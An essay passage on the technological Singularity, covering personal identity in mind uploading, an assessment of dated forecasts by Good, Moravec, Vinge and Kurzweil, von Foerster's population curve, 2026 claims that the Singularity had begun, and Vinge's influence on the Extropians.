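If the electronic mind is conscious, Kurzweil thinks it could still be the same person, mainly because he regards a person as a pattern. In *Who am I — What am I*, an essay reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil (2020) compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes constantly while the shape remains. In the same way, he writes, the particles in his body and brain are completely different from those of a few weeks ago. He overstates this, since the DNA in most neurons of the cortex lasts a lifetime, but many of the brain's other molecules are replaced.

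If a person is a pattern, a computer with the same pattern ought to be the same person. Kurzweil saw the difficulty himself. Engineers could scan him in his sleep and build a copy with all his memories, and he might never find out. If they then told him that they no longer needed his old body, he would object. He therefore concludes that the copy is not him, and his reasoning leads him into a dilemma:

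1. A copy made while he is still alive is not him.
2. If engineers made the copy and then destroyed the original, that would be the end of him.
3. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it would be the end of him too.
4. But his body replaces its own material all the time, so he would constantly be coming to an end.

The essay leaves this unresolved. One possible answer is that gradual replacement and scanning have different histories even if they produce the same result, because replacement keeps one working brain throughout while scanning builds a second one elsewhere. But the surgeon could replace the brain over ten years, ten hours or ten seconds, and it is hard to say how fast the replacement would have to be for the person to die rather than survive.

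Schneider illustrates the duplication problem in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to move his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in the scanner and still has the tumour. The android gets his legal identity, and he goes to live out his days in a colony on the moon.

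The man on the moon and the android both have Jake's pattern, but they cannot both be Jake. If each were the same person as Jake before the scan, they would be the same person as each other, but one is dying and the other isn't. Having the same pattern is therefore not enough to make someone the same person.

Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Under this requirement, the man on the moon is the real Jake, but no one survives uploading. Someone who holds this view could still accept gradual replacement, because the person never jumps from one place to another.

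In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) also object to comparing a mind to a program. They argue that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no location, while minds exist in time and cause things to happen. Kurzweil could reply that a person is the running program, which is a physical process. That is a better view, but two computers running the same program are two processes, so the duplication problem returns.

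The main theories of what a person is give different verdicts on the merger.

| Theory | What a person is | Survives gradual replacement? | Survives uploading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soul theory | An immaterial soul | Only if the soul stays | Only if the soul moves |
| Brain-based materialism | A living brain and body | No | No |
| Psychological continuity | Linked memories, beliefs and character | Yes, if the chips preserve them | Perhaps, but every copy has an equal claim |
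| Pattern with a continuous path | A pattern that never jumps | Yes, if the chips preserve it | No |
| No-self view | An illusion | There is nobody to survive | There is nobody to survive |

### Parfit: identity may not be what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people who worry about which copy is the real one are worrying about the wrong thing. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, he describes a journey to Mars by Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell while destroying the traveller's brain and body. It sends the information by radio to a machine on Mars, which builds a replica out of new matter. In a variation he calls the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, so he and his replica exist at the same time.

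Parfit's argument is clearest in the case of a divided brain. Some people have lived on after losing half their brain, so a person could presumably survive if surgeons moved one working half into a new body. Suppose the surgeons instead move each half into a different body, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be the original. Yet the original person's relation to each is just as good as it would have been if the other operation had failed, and the success of a second operation can hardly amount to the person's death. Parfit concluded that identity can be lost while everything worth caring about in survival remains.

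*Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) explains that, for Parfit, what does matter is Relation R, a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever its cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. For example, an old man may have forgotten his childhood but remember being forty, when he still remembered being ten.

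If Parfit is right, Kurzweil doesn't need to ask whether the copy is him, because a replica that continues his mental life would be about as good as ordinary survival. That is hard to believe when the original is still there. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that on Parfit's own definitions this mental continuity also holds between the two branches, and calls this "interbranch survival". Jake, dying on the moon, would then survive in the android on Earth, though he does not see it that way.

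The philosopher Bernard Williams resisted Parfit's view for a related reason. According to Pomona College's *Parfit’s Teletransporter Notes for November 20*, Williams thought there must be a definite answer to whether I will have some future person's experiences. If that person will be in pain, either I will feel it or I won't. Parfit can reply that this certainty is an illusion, but people who accept his view before they merge must then give up one of their most basic beliefs about themselves.

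### How much change a person can survive

Parfit's view makes copying less worrying, but not the other half of Kurzweil's plan, which is to make the mind vastly larger. An enhanced mind might lose most of the links with its past that an exact copy would keep.

Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells brain enhancements. One gives the customer the mathematical ability of a savant, and another the calm of a Zen master. The most ambitious, called Merge, gradually enhances all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years. Turner and Schneider argue that every person has essential properties, without which that person would no longer exist. If Merge removed one of these, the customer would die and a cleverer person would replace them.

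In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who adds a chip for working memory, then years later another for the Internet, and keeps going. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Together, the enhancements might end the person's existence, even if each one seems harmless.

Ordinary life also changes people greatly, though, and nobody thinks that a child dies by growing up. Schneider's argument therefore does not show that enhancement must end a person, but it does show that someone could die without anyone noticing, because the new being would remember choosing the operation and would probably be pleased with it.

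Under Kurzweil's definition of humans as beings who reach beyond their limits, the enhanced being might count as human. But the definition does not establish whether it would be the same person, which is what someone deciding whether to buy Merge wants to know.

Vinge had the same worry about the future he hoped for. He thought a mind would have to grow to live forever, because one that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. When it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" He believed the later being would contain everything the original had been. But it might still care about almost nothing the original cared about, just as an adult can know everything a toddler knew without sharing the toddler's concerns.

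In Parfit's terms, Vinge's long-lived mind could have complete continuity with the original person but hardly any connectedness. That might satisfy someone who wants their knowledge and projects to lead to something greater, but not someone who wants to be there to see it.

Vinge imagined minds that merge. This reverses the duplication problem, because two people cannot both be identical to the one who results. He suggested that such minds might tell self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Whether they were one person or two would then be a matter of degree.

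### Whether a person and a machine can become one thing

The historian Jason Morgan rejects the premise that people and computers can merge. In *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, Morgan (2025) accepts that computers keep improving but says of their becoming one thing with people that "there is no evidence that this is possible." He argues that minds deal in meaning and computers only in information. People know that a dropped egg breaks because they live in a world where eggs break, while programmers had to write such facts down for a computer. In his view, a merger would require people to become computers or computers to become people, and in either case there would be nothing left to merge.

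Morgan is right about the evidence so far. Today's implants carry messages between a person and a device, and no experiment has produced a single mind that includes both. His dilemma is less convincing, because two things can form a whole without either turning into the other, as the two halves of a brain do. When surgeons cut the fibres between them to treat severe epilepsy, each half could sometimes respond to information that the other lacked. The unity of an ordinary mind thus depends partly on physical connections, and engineers might be able to build more of them. Morgan also believes that an immaterial soul animates the brain. If true, this would be a good reason to expect a merger to fail, but Kurzweil does not share the premise.

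Better evidence would come from a device that a person did not have to consult. Suppose it stored a memory found nowhere in the brain. If the person simply remembered the event, combined the memory with other thoughts as easily as any other, and lost it when the device was off, the device would be working as part of the person's mind. This would not show that the device itself has experiences.

Schneider proposes a "chip test" for whether a chip can support consciousness. Surgeons would use a chip to replace tissue in a part of the brain that supports conscious experience, and researchers would ask the patient whether anything was missing. If the patient reported a loss, the chip might be made of the wrong material, or it might have failed to copy some function of the tissue. Researchers would have to rule out the second explanation before concluding that the material was at fault.

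A good result would be harder to interpret. If the chip copied the function perfectly, the patient would report no change whether or not experience had faded. Chalmers admits this about his own switch experiment, writing that "we know what the result will be". He still thinks the patient's report would be hard to dispute. It would persuade most people, and probably the patient most of all, but it could not refute the view that Joe is wrong about the uniforms.

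No comparable test exists for whether the person survives. Turner and Schneider point out that a person and their conscious upload would behave alike and both believe they were the original. They want regulators to make companies tell customers about the dispute over personal identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. For now, they recommend biological enhancements over those that replace parts of the brain with chips.

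## How the dated predictions have turned out

Although nobody can yet test whether a person would survive a merger, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil all made dated forecasts, which anyone can check once the dates have passed.

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". He gave only better-than-even odds, so the failed prediction doesn't prove that he reasoned badly, but no machine in 2000 came close to surpassing people at every intellectual activity.

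Moravec changed his dates several times, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing speed at about a trillion operations per second, and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in ten years, but no such project followed. For *Mind Children* (1988) he raised the estimate to 10 trillion. He predicted human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010, and the necessary hardware in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he expected brain-equivalent hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. By then he had raised his estimate to 100 trillion, and he expected human-level AI by 2040.

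His hardware forecasts have done well. At the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips had a peak speed of about 90 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the price of 100 trillion should have fallen to $1,000 during 2026. But by 2004 several supercomputers, one of them built for about six million dollars, had already passed 10 trillion operations per second, his 1988 estimate of the brain's speed. None was intelligent by 2010, and nobody yet had the software to make use of that speed.

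In the abstract of his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He was more cautious in the text, where he said he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" has no fixed deadline. In notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge kept the same range and called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome", so a disaster that stopped technology would not count against his prediction.

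Since his 2005 book, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. In his 2024 book he also dates the merger, writing that by the late 2030s "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological," as quoted in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*. He makes the outcome of the Singularity conditional, though not its date. He says life will become profoundly better if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and that human survival is in question if they fail.

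| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level intelligence in supercomputers | By 2010 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988: hardware to match a brain for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Came true, by his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1998: the same hardware in cheap machines | 2020s | Came true, by his higher estimate |
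| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Three years left |
| Kurzweil: mostly non-biological thinking | Late 2030s | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois used the growth of world population to predict a singularity, in the mathematical sense, on Friday 13 November 2026.

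Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster's group argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population may defend itself better against natural dangers, and so grow faster. They wrote this as

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*),

where *N* is the population and *a*₀ and *k* are constants. If *k* is 1, the population's growth is proportional to its square, which is the same as the feedback equation for AI with *p* = 2. The solution is

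*N* = *K*/τ^*k*,

where *K* is another constant and τ is the number of years left until *N* becomes infinite.

They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, beginning at the time of Christ. The best fit had *K* at 179 billion, *k* at 0.99 and the infinity at 2026.87, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. Because *k* is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the years remaining. The doubling time is about half the years remaining, so it was 33 years in 1960. Under this formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

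The decimal .87 does correspond to mid-November, but the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The prediction fails even with that margin, because a population on course to become infinite in 2032 would already exceed 30 billion.

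| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

Accounts differ on when the population diverged from the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began around 1993, and Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) puts it after 2000. Much of the difference depends on whether one looks at the growth rate or the total. According to Our World in Data, the growth rate peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963, when the curve implied only about 1.6 per cent. By the late 1970s the curve implied more than 2 per cent, and the actual rate had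 dropped below that. But the population was by then so far above the curve that it stayed above it until the mid-1990s. In 1987 Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The population left the curve because people chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster's group had recommended that societies bring the average family down to just over two children. Rocha argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite and meant to show that something would have to limit growth. The United Nations now projects that the population will peak at roughly 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to EcoWatch.

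### What the population curve teaches about hyperbolas

Von Foerster's group thought their forecast was fairly safe because it extended nearly two thousand years of data by only about seventy years, or 4 per cent. But over those seventy years, the predicted population rose from three billion to infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows why a hyperbola can fit well for so long and then fail. It derives von Foerster's curve from a more general growth equation by assuming that the population's size has only a small effect on its growth rate. Near the singularity the effect becomes large, so the approximation breaks down close to the date it is used to predict.

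The date was also less certain than it looked. The group calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the date did not depend on when the prediction was made, unlike the end point of Kurzweil's milestone chart. But Yakovenko, using better data, finds that the population followed a much slower curve until about 1700. That curve reaches infinity in 3130, so Elizabeth's advisers, with accurate figures, would probably have been wrong by about eleven centuries.

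Yakovenko tests for a hyperbola by plotting 1/*N* against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The data from 1700 to 2000 form a nearly straight line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points bend away from it. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko points out that by slightly changing the exponent, they could fit much the same data with singularities in 2030, 2040 or 2050. His own curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of rising to infinity. The population should pass that peak well before 2030 if it keeps growing by 69 million a year.

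Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth has since returned as a hypothesis about software. The cause of the population slowdown does not apply to software, because companies can run as many copies of an AI system as their chips allow. But a population could never have doubled every six months, because a pregnancy takes nine, and Ord's generation time, the time needed to design and train each new AI system, limits software in the same way. The population data also suggest watching the growth rate, which peaked three decades before the total fell below the hyperbolic curve. People who looked only at the total would have noticed the change much too late.

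### Grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's two main dates have not arrived, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019. He counts 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 as correct on one list and 127 of 147 on another.

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, organised an independent check and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2013. He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from two online forums. Of the eighteen people who offered to help, nine took part. They rated the statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all have rated the same ones. A separate group assessed the predictions through Youtopia, a website that rewarded volunteers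 with points.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* uses the same scale and random order. The 34 participants made 3,078 judgments. The table combines "true" with "weakly true", and "false" with "weakly false".

| Graded by | Year predicted | Statements | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first list | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 6% |
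| Kurzweil, second list | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The two volunteer groups judged the same statements, but their scores differed by 12 points, which gives some idea of how much the score depends on the judge. Kurzweil's lowest score for himself is 44 points above the higher volunteer score, so vague wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

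The score depends partly on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. If this counts as two statements, one is a miss and the other is an easy success. Dividing the text can also mean counting a single mistake several times. All 34 assessors of the 2019 predictions agreed that five statements were simply false, and all five were about convincing virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and an artificial sense of touch.

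Kurzweil also interprets his own predictions generously. One reader of the results noticed that he seems to call something "common" if people can buy it and "typical" if seeing it isn't surprising. Another suggested that assessors may not know about the latest products, which would lower the scores they gave, but nobody tested this explanation.

None of these percentages measures how much skill the forecasts took. Armstrong considers even 30 per cent far better than chance, because most of the predictions were specific and could have failed in many ways. He is probably right, but there is no agreed way to calculate what chance would give. The prediction that the 34 assessors rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. A better one was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they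 did. A reader proposed a fairer test, in which ordinary people say in advance which of a forecaster's predictions they believe, and his results are compared with theirs.

Some of Kurzweil's predictions came true later than he expected. Speech recognition and translation on portable devices, for example, became good only shortly before 2019. Others came true for reasons he had not foreseen. He expected most teaching and meetings to be remote by 2019, and for a time in 2020 they were, because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

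If Kurzweil is always about ten years early, human-level AI will come in 2039. If events move at half the speed he expects, the Singularity he forecast in 2005 will come in 2085. Neither correction fits AI, because his date of 2029 for human-level AI no longer looks early. A reader of the 2009 results noticed a likely reason: Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology but does much better on software. Machine intelligence depends mostly on software, while the merger needs new hardware inside living brains. His record therefore supports his date for human-level AI more than his dates for the merger.

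### The sceptics' record

Critics of AI also make predictions, though they seldom call them that. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses two critics, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, alongside Kurzweil. Most sceptics give no date, which makes their predictions hard to assess. A correct record also need not show skill, because anyone could have been right every year since 1965 by predicting that no ultraintelligent machine would appear that year.

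In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked prominent scientists and technologists about the Singularity. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to expect one. He compared it to jet packs and domed cities, which people had imagined vividly but never got, and said that raw processing power would not magically solve every problem. Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, thought a Singularity unlikely, at least for a long time. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the PalmPilot, expected intelligent machines but not runaway growth in their intelligence, because they would need training and would eventually reach limits on computer size and speed.

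No Singularity of the kind the skeptics rejected has happened, so none of them has been proved wrong, but their reasons can still be judged. Pinker was right that processing power was not enough by itself, as the supercomputers of 2004 showed, but he underestimated what it could do with enough data and a general method of learning. Hawkins's reason has held up best, because training is still the slow step in making a better AI system.

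In 2010, the science writer John Horgan responded to Kurzweil's point that the brain's design fits in the genome. His Scientific American article *Singularity Schtick* argued that neuroscience and genetics kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome in the ten years since its first draft. He was right about the brain, which nobody has reverse-engineered. But his conclusion that no one should take Kurzweil seriously did not follow for AI, because engineers built capable systems without copying the brain. Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake" argument failed for the same reason.

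Sceptics who give dates can be as wrong as enthusiasts. In the autumn of 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a cognitive scientist at MIT, said that computers able to interpret images by themselves were at least 20 years away. One month later, according to The American Scholar, Google released a program that could do it. Modis did better when he forecast that the milestones implied by an exponential curve would not appear, although AI became a milestone ten years earlier than he expected.

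Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), publicly changed his mind about how remote human-level AI was. In that book he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. Hofstadter long regarded Kurzweil's forecasts as a mixture of sense and nonsense, and in 2022 he still described the language model GPT-3 as clueless. A year later he told an interviewer that the progress of AI had undermined some of his deepest beliefs, and that he feared machines would soon far surpass people. His fear doesn't prove that they will, but he no longer found the arguments he had made for decades against near-term human-level AI convincing.

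### Declarations that the Singularity has begun

In 2026 several technology executives said that the Singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the weaker claim that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

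These statements followed similar ones in 2025. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all* that Musk put the world "on the event horizon" that February, and that Altman put it past the event horizon in June. Altman has also said that there is no single tipping point, so it is difficult to say what would prove him wrong. Clark is more specific. Kahn reports that he uses "singularity" to mean the moment when AI accelerates science to a pace that people struggle to keep up with.

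The Collisons, who admit that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", offered economic evidence. From January 2026, companies incorporated through Stripe's service for founders at more than twice the previous rate. Sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, and the typical new customer earned 50 per cent more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. A separate analysis of US census data found a 20 per cent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the number of larger new firms hardly changed.

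All this suggests that AI agents have made it much easier to start a business. Cheap software that did the work of an ordinary assistant could have the same effect, so the evidence does not show that the change comes from superhuman minds, which Vinge considered essential to the Singularity.

### AI's results in mathematics

Mathematics provides better evidence, because the best mathematicians had failed for generations to solve some of its problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Li and colleagues note that the case with no outside force remains unsolved. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem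 together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Li and colleagues describe them as 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the community behind the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof a day later. Alpöge, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said he had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

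Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote in October that such results do not point to a Singularity. He argues that inventing concepts is a deeper part of mathematics than proving theorems. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. AI systems learn by improving a score, and Klainerman asks what score could have led a machine to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

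His question is a good one, although natural selection also works by something like a score, the number of surviving offspring, and it produced people who discovered both. He also made his case before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that AI can settle the most famous problems in the subject, but not, by itself, that it can invent theories like Galois's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proving theorems and at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman called this irresponsible. Mathematicians will know who was right by whether they adopt definitions that machines propose.

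### Which criteria December 2026 meets

Whether the Singularity has begun depends on whose criterion one applies.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Good: a machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | Partly met |
| Good: machines design better machines in a runaway | Unmet |
| Vinge: technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Partly met |
| Vinge: the idea of the Singularity becomes a commonplace | Met |
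| Vinge: machines cause true technological unemployment | Unmet |
| Vinge: a new reality replaces the human era | Unmet |
| Kurzweil: AI reaches human level | Partly met, before its date |
| Kurzweil, 2005: progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow | Partly met, in mathematics |
| Kurzweil, 2024: people merge with AI and expand their minds a millionfold | Unmet |

Good's definition is the most demanding, because it covers every intellectual activity and every person. AI has now done things in mathematics that no person managed in more than a century and a half. But Claude needed Alpöge's guidance in the earlier stages, so it does not far surpass everyone at everything. METR's measurements show AI's abilities growing quickly, but people still direct AI research, so there is no runaway yet. A proof about prime numbers is also weak evidence of a runaway, because an AI system that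 can prove theorems is not necessarily better at designing AI.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" is a mind as different from ours as ours is from a dog's. He pointed out that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. Ten thousand agents working on one problem look like the weak kind, since they could be doing what a very large team of mathematicians would do with enough time. Success on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way, because mathematicians had already spent many working lifetimes on it. But that success could still come from greater speed and persistence, so it does not establish that the machine thinks in a way people never could.

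Only some of the symptoms Vinge expected before the Singularity have appeared. He thought the idea would spread until it was commonplace, and heads of companies now mention it to their investors. He expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, as it has in programming and mathematics, but the mass unemployment he associated with this has not arrived. He also expected hardware progress to level off if no Singularity were coming, and it has not. He described the Singularity itself as an event that would be over within months or even days and leave people no longer in charge, but governments, companies and laboratories still decide what AI systems are for.

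Mathematics has come closest to the Singularity as Kurzweil defined it in 2005, the point at which people without enhancements can no longer keep up. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the manuscripts OpenAI released in a single day. A computer can verify a proof long before any mathematician understands it, but few other fields can check results this way. A new drug still needs years of trials in patients, however quickly an AI system designs it, so drug development cannot move too fast for people to follow in the same way.

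Kurzweil's 2024 definition of the Singularity requires a merger of human and machine intelligence, but today's brain implants restore lost abilities to a few dozen people. He could be right that AI will reach human level by 2029 and still be wrong about the merger, if people's thinking remains entirely biological into the late 2030s.

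## Vernor Vinge's influence on the movement

Vernor Vinge gave the word "Singularity" its present meaning more than forty years before technology executives declared in 2026 that the Singularity had begun. Admirers credit him with far more than the word. After Vinge died in March 2024, the economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* that Vinge's extrapolations are the basis of "basically all of our thinking on the topic to this day". Documents support his influence on the movement's name and on one influential organisation, the Singularity Institute, but many of the movement's ideas did not reach it through him.

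### Vinge's path to the 1993 essay

Vinge sold his first science-fiction story in 1964. In "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* magazine printed in March 1966, scientists raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence by linking its brain to a computer. Vinge (2005) named Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) as the earliest story he knew of that used such a link. Vinge wanted to write a sequel in which a human received the same treatment. He later recalled that *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, told him no one could write it. The problem, that an author cannot portray a mind far better than his own, is an early form of the "opaque wall" that Vinge described in 1993.

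His novella *True Names* (1981) grew out of his experience using his university's computer from home. He told Wired, in *Singular Visionary*, that he began doing this after the university got a small machine with a few dial-in lines in 1978 or 1979. In the story, people meet in an artificial world on a global computer network and hide their real names. Two of them briefly take over most of the network's computing power and become far more intelligent than any human. The novella became a cult classic among hackers, and copies were hard to find. One commenter in MetaFilter's *Cyberspace the Singularity Belief Circles oh my* (2007) checked a second-hand bookshop in Austin weekly for years before finding the first edition.

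In January 1983, Vinge presented the idea as a forecast in a short column for *Omni*, a popular science and science fiction magazine. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he called "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in Klainerman). Fisher and Severini consider the column the first published claim that a Singularity is inevitable. Vinge was surer of the outcome than of how it would happen, which he said nobody could yet predict.

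*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) got around Campbell's objection by building its plot around a Singularity without describing it. The characters travel into the far future inside force fields that stop time. They come out to find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century, and they argue over whether humanity died or became something greater.

Ten years after the column, Vinge set out his full case in the essay he presented at the NASA-sponsored symposium. He added dates, four possible routes and the argument that competition would make a ban useless. NASA's sponsorship put the essay in the agency's conference proceedings and on its technical reports server, but it was not an endorsement.

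Vinge's essay spread easily because a notice at the top lets anyone copy, translate and distribute the whole text in any medium if they keep the notice. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter, and Hans Moravec's web pages at Carnegie Mellon University hosted a copy. Kurzweil's website reprinted it as *What is the Singularity?*. In a comment on Noahpinion, someone who worked on the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* recalled that Vinge had contributed the essay to that book too. The essay also influenced fiction. Later writers have often dealt with the Singularity, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*.

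Vinge wrote in the essay that radical ideas had once taken decades to enter the wider culture but now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. His own idea spread at the older pace, with twenty-two years passing between the *Omni* column and Kurzweil's bestseller.

### The Extropians and a new word

The Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, were among the first to organise around ideas like Vinge's. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, the philosopher Max More began publishing the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. An email list followed in 1991. All this happened before Vinge's 1993 essay, so the early members must have come across his idea in his fiction or the *Omni* column.

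The group's glossary, which More first compiled almost ten years before this version (More, 2001), credits "Singularity" to "Vernor Vinge, 1986", which points to his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, published that year. More defines the Singularity as a time when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", driven by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps mind uploading. He kept Vinge's limit on prediction but dropped the requirement that a greater-than-human mind cause the change. "Self-guided" also implies that people are in charge of their own evolution, which Vinge did not expect.

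The Singularity was only one of the group's interests. A 1995 cover story in The Observer listed its other sources, including the libertarian writers Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek, Nietzsche, comic books, nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Members took optimistic new names, such as Max More, who had been Max O'Connor. In Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, the two questions about the Singularity are numbers 24 and 25, after those on uploading, nanotechnology and cryonics.

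One of its members, Mark Plus, coined the word "singularitarian". The coinage is usually dated to 1991, although in December 2001 More mentioned it as an obvious term he had yet to add to his glossary. At first, a singularitarian was someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity in human history.

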